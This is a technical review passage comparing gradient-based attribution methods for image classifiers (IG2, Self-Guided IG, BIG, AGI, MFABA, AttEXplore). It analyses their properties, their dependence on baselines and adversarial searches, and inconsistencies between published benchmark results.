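Zhuo and Ge show that IG2 satisfies completeness, implementation invariance, symmetry, and the requirement that a feature the model ignores scores zero. Two of these properties need qualification because IG2's path depends on a hidden layer.

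The IG2 paper's version of implementation invariance requires the two networks to have the same hidden representations as well as the same outputs. The usual axiom requires only the same outputs, and IG2 can fail it. For example, multiplying one hidden value by 10 and dividing its weight in the last layer by 10 would leave every output the same but change the distances that guide the path.

The IG2 paper's symmetry proof likewise assumes that swapping the two features leaves the hidden representation unchanged. The classifier $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, with the inputs themselves as its representation, violates this assumption. Its two features are interchangeable, but IG2 gives them attributions of 1 and 0.5 for the input (1,1) and the reference (0, 0.5). *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* makes the related point that paths like those of AGI and IG2 don't automatically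 preserve a model's symmetries.

Completeness can fail when the path runs along a crease in the function. Zhuo and Ge illustrate IG2 with $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$, the input (3,3) and the reference (0,0). IG gives $x_2$ a score of zero, because $x_1$ is always the larger term on the straight line. IG2's path first lowers $x_1$ from 3 to 2, where the two terms are equal. It then lowers $x_1$ and $x_2$ in turn until it reaches (0,1), so $x_2$ gets some credit, which seems more sensible. But applying the formula above to this path gives scores of about 3 and 2, which add up to 5, while the function changes by only 3. Shorter steps don't help, because the path keeps crossing the crease.

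### Experiments with IG2

Zhuo and Ge tested IG2 on ImageNet photographs, questions from the TREC dataset sorted by type of answer, maps of defects on silicon wafers, and CelebA portraits labelled with attributes such as black hair. They averaged its scores over several references, usually about 10. The table gives their versions of the insertion and deletion scores, in that order:

| Dataset | IG | Guided IG | Expected Gradients | IG2 |
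|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.476 / 0.205 | 0.545 / 0.212 | 0.557 / 0.116 | 0.656 / 0.115 |
| TREC questions | 0.937 / 0.159 | 0.938 / 0.156 | 0.940 / 0.141 | 0.942 / 0.140 |
| Wafer maps | 0.829 / 0.061 | 0.789 / 0.050 | 0.883 / 0.038 | 0.898 / 0.036 |
| CelebA | 0.740 / 0.314 | 0.744 / 0.370 | 0.737 / 0.293 | 0.815 / 0.205 |

The most useful comparison is with Expected Gradients, which drew its baselines from the same distribution as IG2's references, so IG2's advantage comes from how it uses those references. The gain in insertion score is large on ImageNet and CelebA, small on the wafer maps and negligible on the questions. The deletion scores are nearly equal except on CelebA.

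IG2 doesn't score best on every test. DeepSHAP had a better deletion score than IG2 on the wafer maps, 0.029, and matched the experts' annotations slightly better on one of two measures. On a synthetic benchmark with five features, IG2 had the best faithfulness score, 0.610 against 0.596 for Expected Gradients, but a worse infidelity score than IG. Zhuo and Ge didn't compare IG2 with AGI.

They also used the wafer maps to separate the effect of the starting point from that of the path. With a straight path, replacing training examples with IG2's starting point raised the insertion score from 0.777 to 0.842. Following IG2's own path from there raised it to 0.898. Both changes seem to help, but the evidence comes from a single dataset, which has an obvious reference, a wafer without defects, while ImageNet has no such natural choice.

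The cost is high. One ImageNet picture took 108 seconds, compared with 37 for Guided IG and 8 for IG.

### Is the reference a baseline by another name?

How far the reference determines the scores depends on the layer in which IG2 measures distance. On the small classifier $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ with input (1,1), one could use the two inputs as the representation, or the logit. With short enough steps, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

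| Reference | Distance measured in the inputs | Distance measured in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 and 1 | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.2 and 1 | 0.96 and 0.24 |

If IG2 measures distance in the inputs, its path goes straight to the reference, so it is the same as IG with the reference as its baseline. Changing the reference then reverses the ranking. If IG2 measures distance in the logit, its path goes straight down the gradient until the logit matches the reference's. The reference then affects only the total credit, which always splits 4 to 1, as in BIG. The last hidden layer of a deep network lies between these extremes.

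Zhuo and Ge present IG2 as a solution to the arbitrary choice of baseline, but they also call the reference a major setting. They found that the scores depend on the reference's class, and much less on which example of that class the user picks. Their tests bear out the importance of the class:

- For a handwritten 5, references showing a 3, a 6 and a 9 led IG2 to highlight different areas. When the researchers filled in those areas, the network's prediction changed to the reference digit.
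- For a question about the name of a Protestant revolt, references from some classes raised the score of the word "name", but questions about people and places didn't.
- On CelebA, the scores got worse as the reference portrait differed from the input in more attributes.

On ImageNet, the researchers compared references from the network's other top predictions with references from random classes:

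| Pictures | References | Match with annotations | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With distracting objects | Top predictions | 0.905 | 0.901 | 0.084 |
| With distracting objects | Random classes | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.086 |
| Plain background | Top predictions | 0.755 | 0.537 | 0.119 |
| Plain background | Random classes | 0.781 | 0.568 | 0.126 |

Zhuo and Ge suggest using references from similar classes for pictures with distracting objects and from random classes for the others. The two choices give only modestly different results, and the advice is somewhat circular because the user has to decide in advance which objects are distractions. In one of Zhuo and Ge's examples, references from similar classes reduced the scores on a musician holding a saxophone. If the network had recognised the saxophone partly from the musician, the lower scores would hide part of what its prediction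 was based on.

For the user, choosing a reference therefore amounts to choosing a baseline, because another reasonable reference gives another explanation. As with GANMEX, though, the reference's class is part of the question, so someone who wants to know why a digit is a 5 and not a 6 should use a 6 as the reference. Averaging over random classes no longer answers such a specific question, and somebody still has to choose the distribution, as with Expected Gradients.

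The standard for a good baseline is clearer in medicine. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines a perfect baseline for a scan as its counterfactual without the disease. IG with this baseline gives nonzero scores only to the diseased parts, because only they differ between the two images. Under mild assumptions, the closer an approximate baseline is to the perfect one, the tighter the upper bound on the error in its scores. A closer baseline may still give worse scores, since the bound limits only the worst case.

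IG2 can do badly with a random reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tested it with random references on three networks. On flower photographs, IG2 did worse than plain IG with a black baseline on all three networks, with insertion scores of 0.171, 0.329 and 0.205 against IG's 0.274, 0.385 and 0.325. On pet photographs and on ImageNet, IG2 beat IG on all three. Guided IG had better insertion scores than IG2 on two of the three networks on ImageNet.

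### Self-Guided IG: finding a path with random noise

Self-Guided IG, or SIGMA, removes both the baseline and the reference. Henry, Ruget and colleagues object in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) that IG2 depends on a manually chosen reference and on a hidden layer that can be hard to choose in a vision transformer. SIGMA adds noise to the picture until the network's probability for the predicted class falls below 1%.

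Each step works like this:

1. Draw a random pattern $\Delta$ that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel.
2. Add a multiple $c$ of the pattern to the picture, subtract the same multiple from another copy, and compute the class probability $f$ for both.
3. Move the picture along the pattern in whichever direction lowers the probability:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} - a\,\frac{f(x_{k-1} + c\Delta) - f(x_{k-1} - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta .$$

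4. Compute the gradient $g_k$ at the new point and add it to the scores, after rescaling it so that its entries add up to the fall in probability.

The number $a$ sets the length of the step. For small $c$, the estimated direction equals the gradient on average, but a single step moves every pixel equally far, whether it matters or not. The path therefore says little about individual pixels, and the differences between their scores come from the gradients in step 4. The score of pixel $i$ is

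$$\mathrm{SIGMA}_i = \sum_k g_{k,i}\,\frac{f(x_{k-1}) - f(x_k)}{\sum_j g_{k,j}} .$$

The rescaling is meant to deal with saturation. It gives the gradient little weight where the probability hardly changes, so flat regions should add little noise. On a picture of a ladybird, Henry and colleagues found that gradients from the steep part of the path ranked the pixels much better than those from the flat part, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.69. A random ranking scored 0.42.

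But the formula isn't the path integral that IG uses, because it leaves out how far each pixel moved. It satisfies completeness only because the rescaling forces the sum to be right. Random numbers in place of the gradients would also satisfy completeness, as long as their sum wasn't zero.

The division can also produce misleading scores when positive and negative slopes nearly cancel. For example, if two features have slopes of 2 and −2.1 and the probability falls by 0.3, the slopes add up to −0.1 and the scores are −6 and 6.3. These scores have the right total, but both have the wrong sign and are far larger than any possible change in a probability. On the small classifier, both slopes are positive, so SIGMA avoids this problem and splits the credit 2 to 1.

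SIGMA preserves symmetry only if interchangeable features get the same random signs at every step, according to the supplement to *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026). If the signs are independent, the chance that two such features match is one half at each step, and less than one in a thousand over ten steps. Averaging over several paths reduces the resulting differences, and the paper uses seven.

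### Results for Self-Guided IG

Henry and colleagues measured how quickly a network's confidence returns as the highest-scoring pixels of a picture reappear, a close relative of the insertion test. The results are averages over 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Network | IG | Guided IG | IG2 | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
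| MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.75 |

SIGMA comes first on the three convolutional networks, though by only 0.01 on two of them, and IG is slightly better on the transformer. The researchers left IG2 out of the transformer comparison because it gave no meaningful heatmaps there. SIGMA may have benefited from averaging over seven noisy paths, while IG and Guided IG used one each. Averaging over noisy copies had raised IG's scores considerably in the Guided IG experiments.

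On CT scans with lung nodules, SIGMA had the best score on the confidence test, 0.76 against 0.72 for IG. But its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the area marked by radiologists in only 58% of cases, compared with 94% for IG. On X-rays of luggage, SIGMA did best on all three measures, and its highest-scoring pixel was in the right place in 58% of cases, compared with 53% for Guided IG and 23% for IG. IG2, with random references, came last on every measure on both datasets.

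SIGMA's endpoints are effectively adversarial examples. Depending on the run, a noisy goldfish image ended up classified as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead, although its hidden representation was not close to those classes. Retraining a network on such images made it more resistant to noise and to another attack. Random noise determines the starting point, so the user no longer chooses one.

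The user must also set the stopping probability, noise size, step length and number of paths. The supplement to *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* reports stable heatmaps over a broad range of noise sizes and step lengths. Stopping too early leaves gaps in the heatmap, but lowering the stopping probability from 1% to 0.1% raised the time for one picture from 27 to 116 seconds with little benefit. The reported times are hard to reconcile. In one place, seven paths take 27 seconds and IG takes 42, while in another, a single path takes 40 seconds on average and IG takes 5.

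### Choosing a prediction instead of a picture

SIGMA lowers the probability of one class without controlling which classes gain. *FRInGe* specifies the whole prediction at the end of the path, with every class equally likely. It defines a smooth sequence of predictions from the original prediction to this uniform one, and at each step changes the picture so that the network's prediction follows this sequence.

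Equal probabilities are a more natural definition of "no information" than a black image, but more than one picture can produce them. In one example without a penalty on rough changes, the prediction became much less certain although the picture looked almost the same, and the heatmap was speckled. With the penalty, the changes were smoother and concentrated on parts of the object. The strength of this penalty and the limit on the size of each step affected the quality scores most.

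The path may also stop before the probabilities are equal, and the scores then account for the change from that stopping point. On six ImageNet networks, FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per picture, about 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 points.

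## What happens when the adversarial example is poor

When an attack fails, methods that rely on it still produce a heatmap. BIG, AGI and MFABA sum gradients starting from wherever the search ended, and a heatmap from a bad starting point can look as convincing as a heatmap from a good one.

A search for an adversarial example can go wrong by ending without leaving the original class, or by crossing a boundary much farther away than the nearest one. It may also pass through several other classes on the way to its target, or cross at a quirk of the boundary that other networks don't share.

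### Searches that never leave the class

Wang and colleagues published success rates for BIG's search:

| Network | Largest distance PGD tried | Searches that succeeded | Mean distance, PGD only | Mean distance, with Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 1.1 | 72.1% | 0.549 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet, robust to a total change of 3.0 | 6.0 | 74.1% | 2.870 | 2.617 |
| ImageNet, robust to 4/255 per pixel value | 6.0 | 98.9% | 2.385 | 2.058 |
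| ImageNet, robust to 8/255 per pixel value | 6.0 | 99.1% | 2.378 | 1.949 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.0 | 98.7% | 0.412 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to a total change of 0.5 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 1.288 | 1.096 |

On the standard ImageNet network, 27.9% of searches for an adversarial example failed. At that rate, the search found none for about 420 of the 1,500 photographs in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, and for those BIG started from the last point that PGD reached. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher success rates on robust networks to the larger distances they allowed there, so a success rate depends on the search settings as well as on the network.

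BIG's bounding-box scores are averages over all 1,500 photographs. Separate scores for the successful and failed searches would show whether crossing a boundary improves the attribution, and computing them would need no new attacks.

AGI can fail in the same way. Pan and colleagues limit the number of attack steps because the attack can get stuck at a local maximum of the target class's probability. With 20 steps of 0.05, no feature can move by more than 1. When the steps run out, the picture may still be in its original class, or in a third class. AGI adds the scores from these unfinished paths to the total just like those from successful ones, and Pan and colleagues don't report how many paths reached their target.

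AGI has some protection against an attack that barely lowers the predicted class's probability, because the scores from each path add up to the fall in that probability. Such a path adds little in total, but it can still add noise if large positive and negative scores cancel in the sum.

With the settings that Zhu and colleagues list for MFABA, 50 sharp steps cover a distance of at most 0.5. Wang and colleagues measured an average distance to the boundary of 0.548 on a standard ImageNet network, so many searches would probably stop short of it. But the two papers may scale pixel values differently, and the sharp version may have used a larger learning rate than the one listed. A success rate would have shown how many searches reached the boundary.

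### How stopping early can reverse a ranking

A small classifier shows how much an unfinished search can matter:

$$z = x_1 - 0.5 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.8).$$

At the input (1,1), the logit is 0.9 and the prediction is positive. The slope in $x_2$ is 2 while $x_2$ is above 0.8 and zero below that. The slope in $x_1$ is always 1. An AGI-style attack with signed steps of 0.1, scored in the logit, goes like this:

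| Steps taken | Point | Logit | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After two steps, $x_2$ reaches the kink in the ReLU, where software normally sets the slope to zero, so only $x_1$ moves from then on. If the attack stops there, $x_1$ scores 0.2 and $x_2$ scores 0.4, so $x_2$ seems twice as important. If it continues until the class changes at step six, $x_1$ scores 0.6 and $x_2$ still scores 0.4, so $x_1$ ranks first.

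The later ranking explains the classification better. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the logit to −0.1 and changes the class, while setting $x_2$ to zero only lowers it to 0.5, because changing $x_2$ can lower the logit by at most 0.4. The unfinished attack therefore gives the higher score to a feature that couldn't change the class on its own.

BIG has the same problem. The nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.8), which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.4. If the search failed and BIG started from (0.8, 0.8) instead, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.4.

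A completeness check can't show that the path started in the wrong place. After two steps the scores add up to 0.6, the change in the logit from 0.3 to 0.9. After six steps they add up to 1.0, the change from −0.1 to 0.9. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as a property of every path method in their survey, whatever its path or baseline. The check can still detect a poor approximation of the integral.

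In this classifier, the size of the total shows that the attack failed. The boundary is at a logit of zero, so an attack that reached it would have a total of at least 0.9. With more than two classes, the boundary has no fixed logit, so the user has to run one forward pass to check which class the model predicts at the last point.

The evidence from real networks is limited. In *IG2* (2024), Zhuo and Ge varied the number of steps for a photograph of a Doberman, with a gorilla as the reference. The heatmap hardly changed once the search had nearly converged, so they recommend allowing enough steps for most searches to converge. This advice is reasonable, but one photograph can't show how often stopping earlier would reverse a ranking.

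### Boundary points that are too far away

A search can cross a boundary and still miss the nearest one. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, adding the Carlini–Wagner attack cut the mean distance by 71% but left the success rate at 98.7%, so a success rate can't reveal this problem.

PGD's settings probably explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues ran it with allowed distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. PGD is designed to raise the loss as much as possible, which tends to push the picture to the edge of the allowed region. Even with the smallest setting, it will often end about 0.2 from the original picture when the boundary is only 0.05 away. The Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to find a small change instead.

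Wang and colleagues use these distances to criticise AGI. They describe PGD's route as extremely non-linear and argue that it may not lead to a close adversarial example without help from the other attacks. Their CIFAR-10 data support this argument, but it is weak for the standard ImageNet network, where the other attacks shortened the mean distance by only 0.001.

A starting point that is slightly off may do little harm. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* compared baselines for medical scans and found that IG's scores got gradually worse as the baseline went from the ideal one to two kinds of generated image and then to all zeros. But Mądry and colleagues found that two successful PGD attacks on the same picture can end far apart. On the small classifier $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, moving the starting point from the nearest boundary point to (1,0), which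 is just over twice as far from the input, changes the scores from (0.8, 0.2) to (0, 1).

### Detours through other classes

In *AttEXplore*, Zhu and colleagues criticise AGI because its attacks can detour through other classes, especially if the target class resembles or overlaps with them.

Suppose the probability of "koala" is 0.95 for the original picture. It falls to 0.40 when the picture enters the class "wombat", and to 0.05 when the picture reaches the target, "polecat". AGI's scores add up to 0.90. Of this, 0.35, or 39%, comes from pictures that the network no longer classifies as koalas.

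This effect is limited. Once another class has overtaken "koala", the probability of "koala" can't be above one half, so the rest of the path can't add more than 0.5 to the total. Individual pixel scores can still change by more than 0.5 if the changes partly cancel.

Whether the detour is a mistake depends on what the attribution is meant to explain. The whole path, including the part after "wombat", may help explain why the picture is a koala and not a polecat, but that part is irrelevant if the question is only what keeps the picture in the koala class. AGI mixes the two questions when it adds up paths to 20 random classes.

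### When the class changes but its logit rises

Zhu and colleagues describe another way for an attack to succeed and still give a misleading attribution. A network has three classes, and an attack changes their logits as follows:

| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.338 | 0.356 |
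| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

The logit of C rises from 0.55 to 0.60, but the prediction still changes from C to B because the logit of B rises by more. BIG's scores for the logit of C from this starting point would add up to 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. These scores would imply that the features of the original picture count against C, even though the network predicted C for that picture and not for the altered one.

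MFABA uses probabilities to avoid this. The softmax probability of C depends on all the logits, so it falls from 0.356 to 0.338, and the scores have a positive total. Zhu and colleagues also report that the heatmaps look better with softmax, but their only evidence is example pictures.

Softmax doesn't remove the problem for every attack. If the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 to 0.10, 0.48 and 0.42, the prediction again changes from C to B, but the probability of C rises. MFABA should avoid such an endpoint, because its attack works by lowering the probability of C. AGI could reach it, because its attack is designed only to raise the probability of the target class. This can't happen if the predicted class starts with a probability above one half, because that probability must fall to one half or below before another class can overtake it.

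Another solution is to explain the difference between the two logits, C's minus B's. In Zhu and colleagues' example, this difference goes from 0.05 to −0.05, a total change of 0.10. It changes sign whenever B overtakes C, and it doesn't flatten out near a probability of 1 as softmax does. The explanation then answers the narrower question of why the network chose C over B.

### Boundaries that only one network has

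A problem remains when the adversarial example crosses the nearest boundary at a point that means little outside this particular network. *IG2* lists three properties of a good starting point: it resembles real data, it relates to the picture being explained, and the model puts it in a different class from that picture. According to Zhuo and Ge, an ordinary PGD example has the last two properties but usually doesn't resemble real data.

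The IG2 paper doesn't test how much a poor adversarial example harms the attribution. Its experiment on wafer maps compares black images, training examples and IG2's own starting points, but doesn't include PGD examples.

A researcher can check whether an adversarial example is peculiar to one network by giving it to a second network trained on the same data. If the second network still predicts the original class, the first network's boundary may be unusual near that example, though that alone doesn't make the example a bad starting point.

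### Does AGI's stability depend on the attack?

Zhu and colleagues state in *AttEXplore* that AGI's performance and stability both depend on the quality of its adversarial examples. This is plausible, but the claim comes from their summary of earlier work, and they don't support it with an experiment.

A direct test would be to run AGI repeatedly on the same pictures, varying only the attack strength, step size or random seed, and measure how much each heatmap changes. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The seed would affect only the choice of target classes, since AGI always starts its attack from the unaltered picture.

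The closest evidence comes from AttEXplore++, for which Zhu and colleagues used nine attacks with the same scoring rule. The choice of attack made a large difference. Insertion scores ranged from 0.271 to 0.438 on ResNet-50 and from 0.396 to 0.636 on MaxViT-T. Across the five networks, the best attack scored 35–66% higher than the worst.

Even closely related attacks can lead to different insertion scores. The basic iterative method takes the same kind of signed steps as PGD but normally starts from the image itself, while PGD starts from a random point nearby. Their scores were almost equal on Inception-v3, at 0.406 and 0.407, but differed more on MaxViT-T, at 0.457 and 0.540.

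These results support the claim about performance, but only for AttEXplore's scoring rule. Each attack supplies both the path and the gradients the method sums, so a higher score may come from smoother gradients rather than a better adversarial example.

The evidence on stability is weaker. Zhu and colleagues tried three random seeds and found that the average insertion and deletion scores barely changed. But an average over 1,000 pictures can stay the same while the individual heatmaps change. For the classifier $z = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$ at (1,1), one run can give all the credit to $x_1$ and another to $x_2$, and both get identical insertion and deletion scores because the features are interchangeable. To test stability, researchers would need to compare each picture's heatmaps across seeds.

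### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Using several attacks.** *ABE* criticises MFABA for relying on one basic attack, which limits how much of the boundary it explores. In BIG's search data, adding Carlini–Wagner as a second attack found closer points on five of the six networks, reducing the mean distance by 9–71%. Neither Carlini–Wagner nor AutoPGD raised the success rate on any of them. Allowing larger changes to the input would probably make more of the failed searches succeed, but the resulting points would be farther from the input.

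It isn't clear whether closer points lead to better attributions. The extra attack made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues couldn't run their bounding-box tests there because the dataset has no boxes.

**Sampling more classes.** AGI's insertion score improves when it attacks more classes, as Pan and colleagues found. Each cell gives insertion first and then deletion:

| Classes sampled | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
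|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 / 0.043 | 0.405 / 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.503 / 0.043 | 0.475 / 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.532 / 0.046 | 0.489 / 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.561 / 0.048 | 0.503 / 0.060 |

The score hasn't levelled off at twenty classes, although the returns per class are shrinking. On Inception-v3, going from 5 to 10 classes adds 0.029, and so does going from 10 to 20. On ResNet-152, both doublings add 0.014. Pan and colleagues conclude that the score converges because, on Inception-v3, each additional class adds about 0.014 up to ten classes and only 0.003 after that. The deletion scores get worse as the number of classes increases, by 12% on Inception-v3 and 36% on ResNet-152.

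This doesn't show that more classes compensate for failed attacks. The average may improve because good paths outweigh bad ones, or because twenty comparisons cover more of the object than one. Comparing the scores of paths that reached their targets with the scores of those that didn't would help separate these explanations.

AttEXplore averages gradients over altered copies of the picture, so an unusual gradient at one point has less influence on each step. With the perturbation rate at 48, Zhu and colleagues found that using 20 copies instead of 1 raised the insertion score from 0.459 to 0.471 on Inception-v3, from 0.406 to 0.425 on ResNet-50 and from 0.298 to 0.312 on VGG16. Going from 20 copies to 60 added only 0.003 on each network.

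Averaging therefore helps a little, but it isn't clear whether it leads to a better adversarial example. AttEXplore uses the averaged gradient both to choose the step and to score it. Zhu and colleagues mention that the score could instead use a fresh gradient at the current picture, as in AGI, but they don't report results for this version. Those results would show whether averaging improves the path or only smooths the scores.

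Taking more steps would solve the problem in the early-stopping example. But in AttEXplore, the extra steps that improved insertion also worsened deletion on all three networks, for example from 0.028 to 0.034 on Inception-v3. Zhu and colleagues don't report when the class changed, so some of these steps may have come after the attack had succeeded. AttEXplore++ argues that steps taken after success can make an adversarial example more general, but it doesn't measure their effect on the attribution.

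**Reporting whether the search succeeded** wouldn't improve an attribution, but it would warn the user about a bad one. The software could show the starting point's predicted class, its distance from the input, and the number of steps taken. The attack has already computed most of this. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for researchers includes reporting the baseline and the path, but has no separate item for whether a search succeeded. For BIG on the standard ImageNet network, a simple warning would have appeared on more than a quarter of the heatmaps.

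## How the methods compare, and how reliable the comparisons are

Even a successful attack depends on choices about how to run it. The table shows where each method's path starts, how the path reaches the input, and what the user still has to decide. It also shows which of four properties each method satisfies: completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and symmetry. For methods with a random element, implementation invariance assumes that the same random numbers are used.

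| Method | Starting point | Path | Properties kept | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | A baseline picture | Straight line | All four | Baseline, number of points |
| Guided IG | A baseline picture | Features with the smallest slopes move first | All four | Baseline, share of features per step, anchors |
| BIG | The closest adversarial example that several attacks find | Straight line | All four, for a given starting point | Attacks, measure of distance, distance limits, number of points |
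| AGI | The end of a targeted attack, one for each sampled class | The attack's route | Implementation invariance; completeness approximately, for each class | Number of classes, step size, step limit |
| MFABA | The end of one untargeted attack | The attack's route | Implementation invariance; completeness approximately; symmetry where the gradient exists | Sharp or smooth steps, step size, step limit |
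| AttEXplore | The point after a fixed number of steps | Signed steps along averaged gradients | Implementation invariance | Steps, step size, copies, noise, frequency changes |
| IG2 | The end of a search towards a reference's hidden representation | The search's route | Completeness, except along creases | Reference example, hidden layer, size and number of steps |
| SIGMA | A noisy copy with a class probability below 1% | Random steps | Implementation invariance; completeness, by rescaling | Stopping probability, noise size, step length, number of paths |

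### Have these methods removed the baseline?

AGI's scores describe the change from its starting points to the input, although Wang and colleagues call the method "baseline-free" in their review of gradient methods. The wording in the AttEXplore++ paper is more accurate. Zhu and colleagues define adversarial examples there as "baseline samples" for a particular model, and argue that this eliminates the ambiguity of picking a baseline by hand. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, whether or not anyone states it.

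So the baseline is still there, but an algorithm now finds it. This is an improvement if the scores depend less on the algorithm's settings than they did on the choice of picture. On the small classifier $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ with input (1,1), they do. A hand-picked baseline could give all the credit to either feature. The nearest boundary point depends only on how the user measures distance:

| Measure of distance | Nearest boundary point | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
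|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Largest single change | (⅔, ⅔) | ⅔ | ⅓ |

These are three cases of one rule. Suppose the size of a change $\delta$ is $\big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$. In a linear classifier, the score of each feature is then proportional to

$$|w_i|^q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

The measure of distance changes how unevenly credit is divided among the features, but a feature with a larger weight never ranks below one with a smaller weight. The ranking is therefore stable, but it no longer depends on the input. It is the same as the plain gradient's ranking with signs ignored, and changing a feature's units can still reverse it.

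In a deep network the settings matter more, and they are harder to interpret than a baseline. A user can say what a black image represents, but not what 20 steps of size 0.05 represent. Wang and colleagues object that researchers tune such settings to raise evaluation scores, with no clear reason why the result should explain the model better. The user also can no longer ask a specific question, such as why the bank refused this applicant and not someone of the same age with a higher income.

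### How much of the 2017 warning applies?

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that an adversarial baseline could leave artefacts in the attributions. Their example used an altered picture of a microscope as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. BIG, AGI and MFABA would alter the elephant picture itself, which removes the unrelated picture as a source of artefacts but makes another source more important.

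The small classifier shows both. Lowering both features of another positive-class input, (0.2, 1.7), by 0.1 gives (0.1, 1.6), which is in the negative class and corresponds to the doctored microscope. With this point as the baseline, the IG scores for (1,1) are 1.8 and −0.6. With the unaltered input as the baseline, they would be 1.6 and −0.7. Most of the attribution therefore comes from the difference between the two original inputs. The score of $x_2$ is negative only because the other input had a larger $x_2$.

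If the attack starts from (1,1) itself, no second picture interferes, but the path's starting point then differs from the input only by the attack's alteration. With a straight path, any pixel the attack doesn't change scores zero, however much the network relies on it. The alteration therefore determines all the scores, whereas it had only a small effect on them in the microscope-like example.

Whether this is an artefact depends on what produced the alteration. The alteration reflects the network, because the attack follows the network's gradients, but it also reflects the attack's design, such as equal steps for every pixel or a random starting position. Comparing heatmaps from several attacks on the same picture would help separate the two influences.

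An adversarially altered picture of an elephant still contains evidence of an elephant. An attribution that starts from it therefore explains what would move the original picture out of the class, but omits part of what put it there. For example, if a two-class network gives the original a probability of 0.98 and the path starts at the boundary, where the probability is 0.5, the scores add up to 0.48 and leave the first 0.5 unexplained.

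### Different scores for the same method

Three papers report insertion scores for AGI on Inception-v3 and ImageNet, and the scores differ considerably:

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues, MFABA | Zhu and colleagues, AttEXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.279 | 0.397 |
| BIG | – | 0.484 | 0.356 |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.463 | 0.424 |

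The MFABA and AttEXplore papers both compare AGI with BIG on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and AGI wins five of the six comparisons. BIG wins only on Inception-v3 in the MFABA paper; in the AttEXplore paper, AGI wins on that model too.

The plain gradient helps in investigating the differences because it uses neither an attack nor a path. Its score is 26% lower in the AttEXplore paper than in the AGI paper, while IG's is 23% lower and AGI's is 24% lower. Such similar drops suggest that the AttEXplore test was harder, perhaps because it used different pictures or a different canvas. AGI's lower score in that paper therefore doesn't mean that anyone ran AGI badly.

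The MFABA paper doesn't fit this pattern. Its scores are 42% higher than the AttEXplore paper's for IG, 36% higher for BIG and 9% higher for AGI, but 30% lower for the plain gradient. The results are similar on the other two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. IG and BIG score 28–39% higher, and the plain gradient scores about half as much. AGI's score hardly changes on ResNet-50 and is 13% higher on VGG16. A harder or easier test can't easily explain why some scores are higher and others lower, so the researchers probably ran the methods differently.

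Several differences in settings could have contributed:

- In the MFABA experiments, every attack could take up to 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. Signed steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 0.5, half as far as in Pan and colleagues' experiments.
- AGI's score depends heavily on the number of classes it attacks. Pan and colleagues measured 0.408 with one class and 0.561 with twenty. That gap is wider than the whole spread of AGI's scores across the three papers, and neither later paper lists the number of classes among its main settings.
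- BIG may have done less work per picture in the AttEXplore experiments. IG and AGI ran about three times as fast there as on ResNet-50 in the MFABA paper, which a newer graphics card could explain, but BIG ran nine times as fast.
- The plain gradient may have kept its signs in one paper and lost them in another. The original method ranks pixels by the absolute value of the slope. If the MFABA version kept the signs, pixels with steep negative slopes would have ranked last instead of first.

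None of these explanations is certain. A lighter search could explain BIG's lower score in the AttEXplore paper, but IG lost a slightly larger share of its score, with no sign that its computation was similarly reduced. Unfamiliarity with AGI is unlikely to explain its lower score in the MFABA paper, since Dongxiao Zhu co-wrote both that paper and the original AGI paper.

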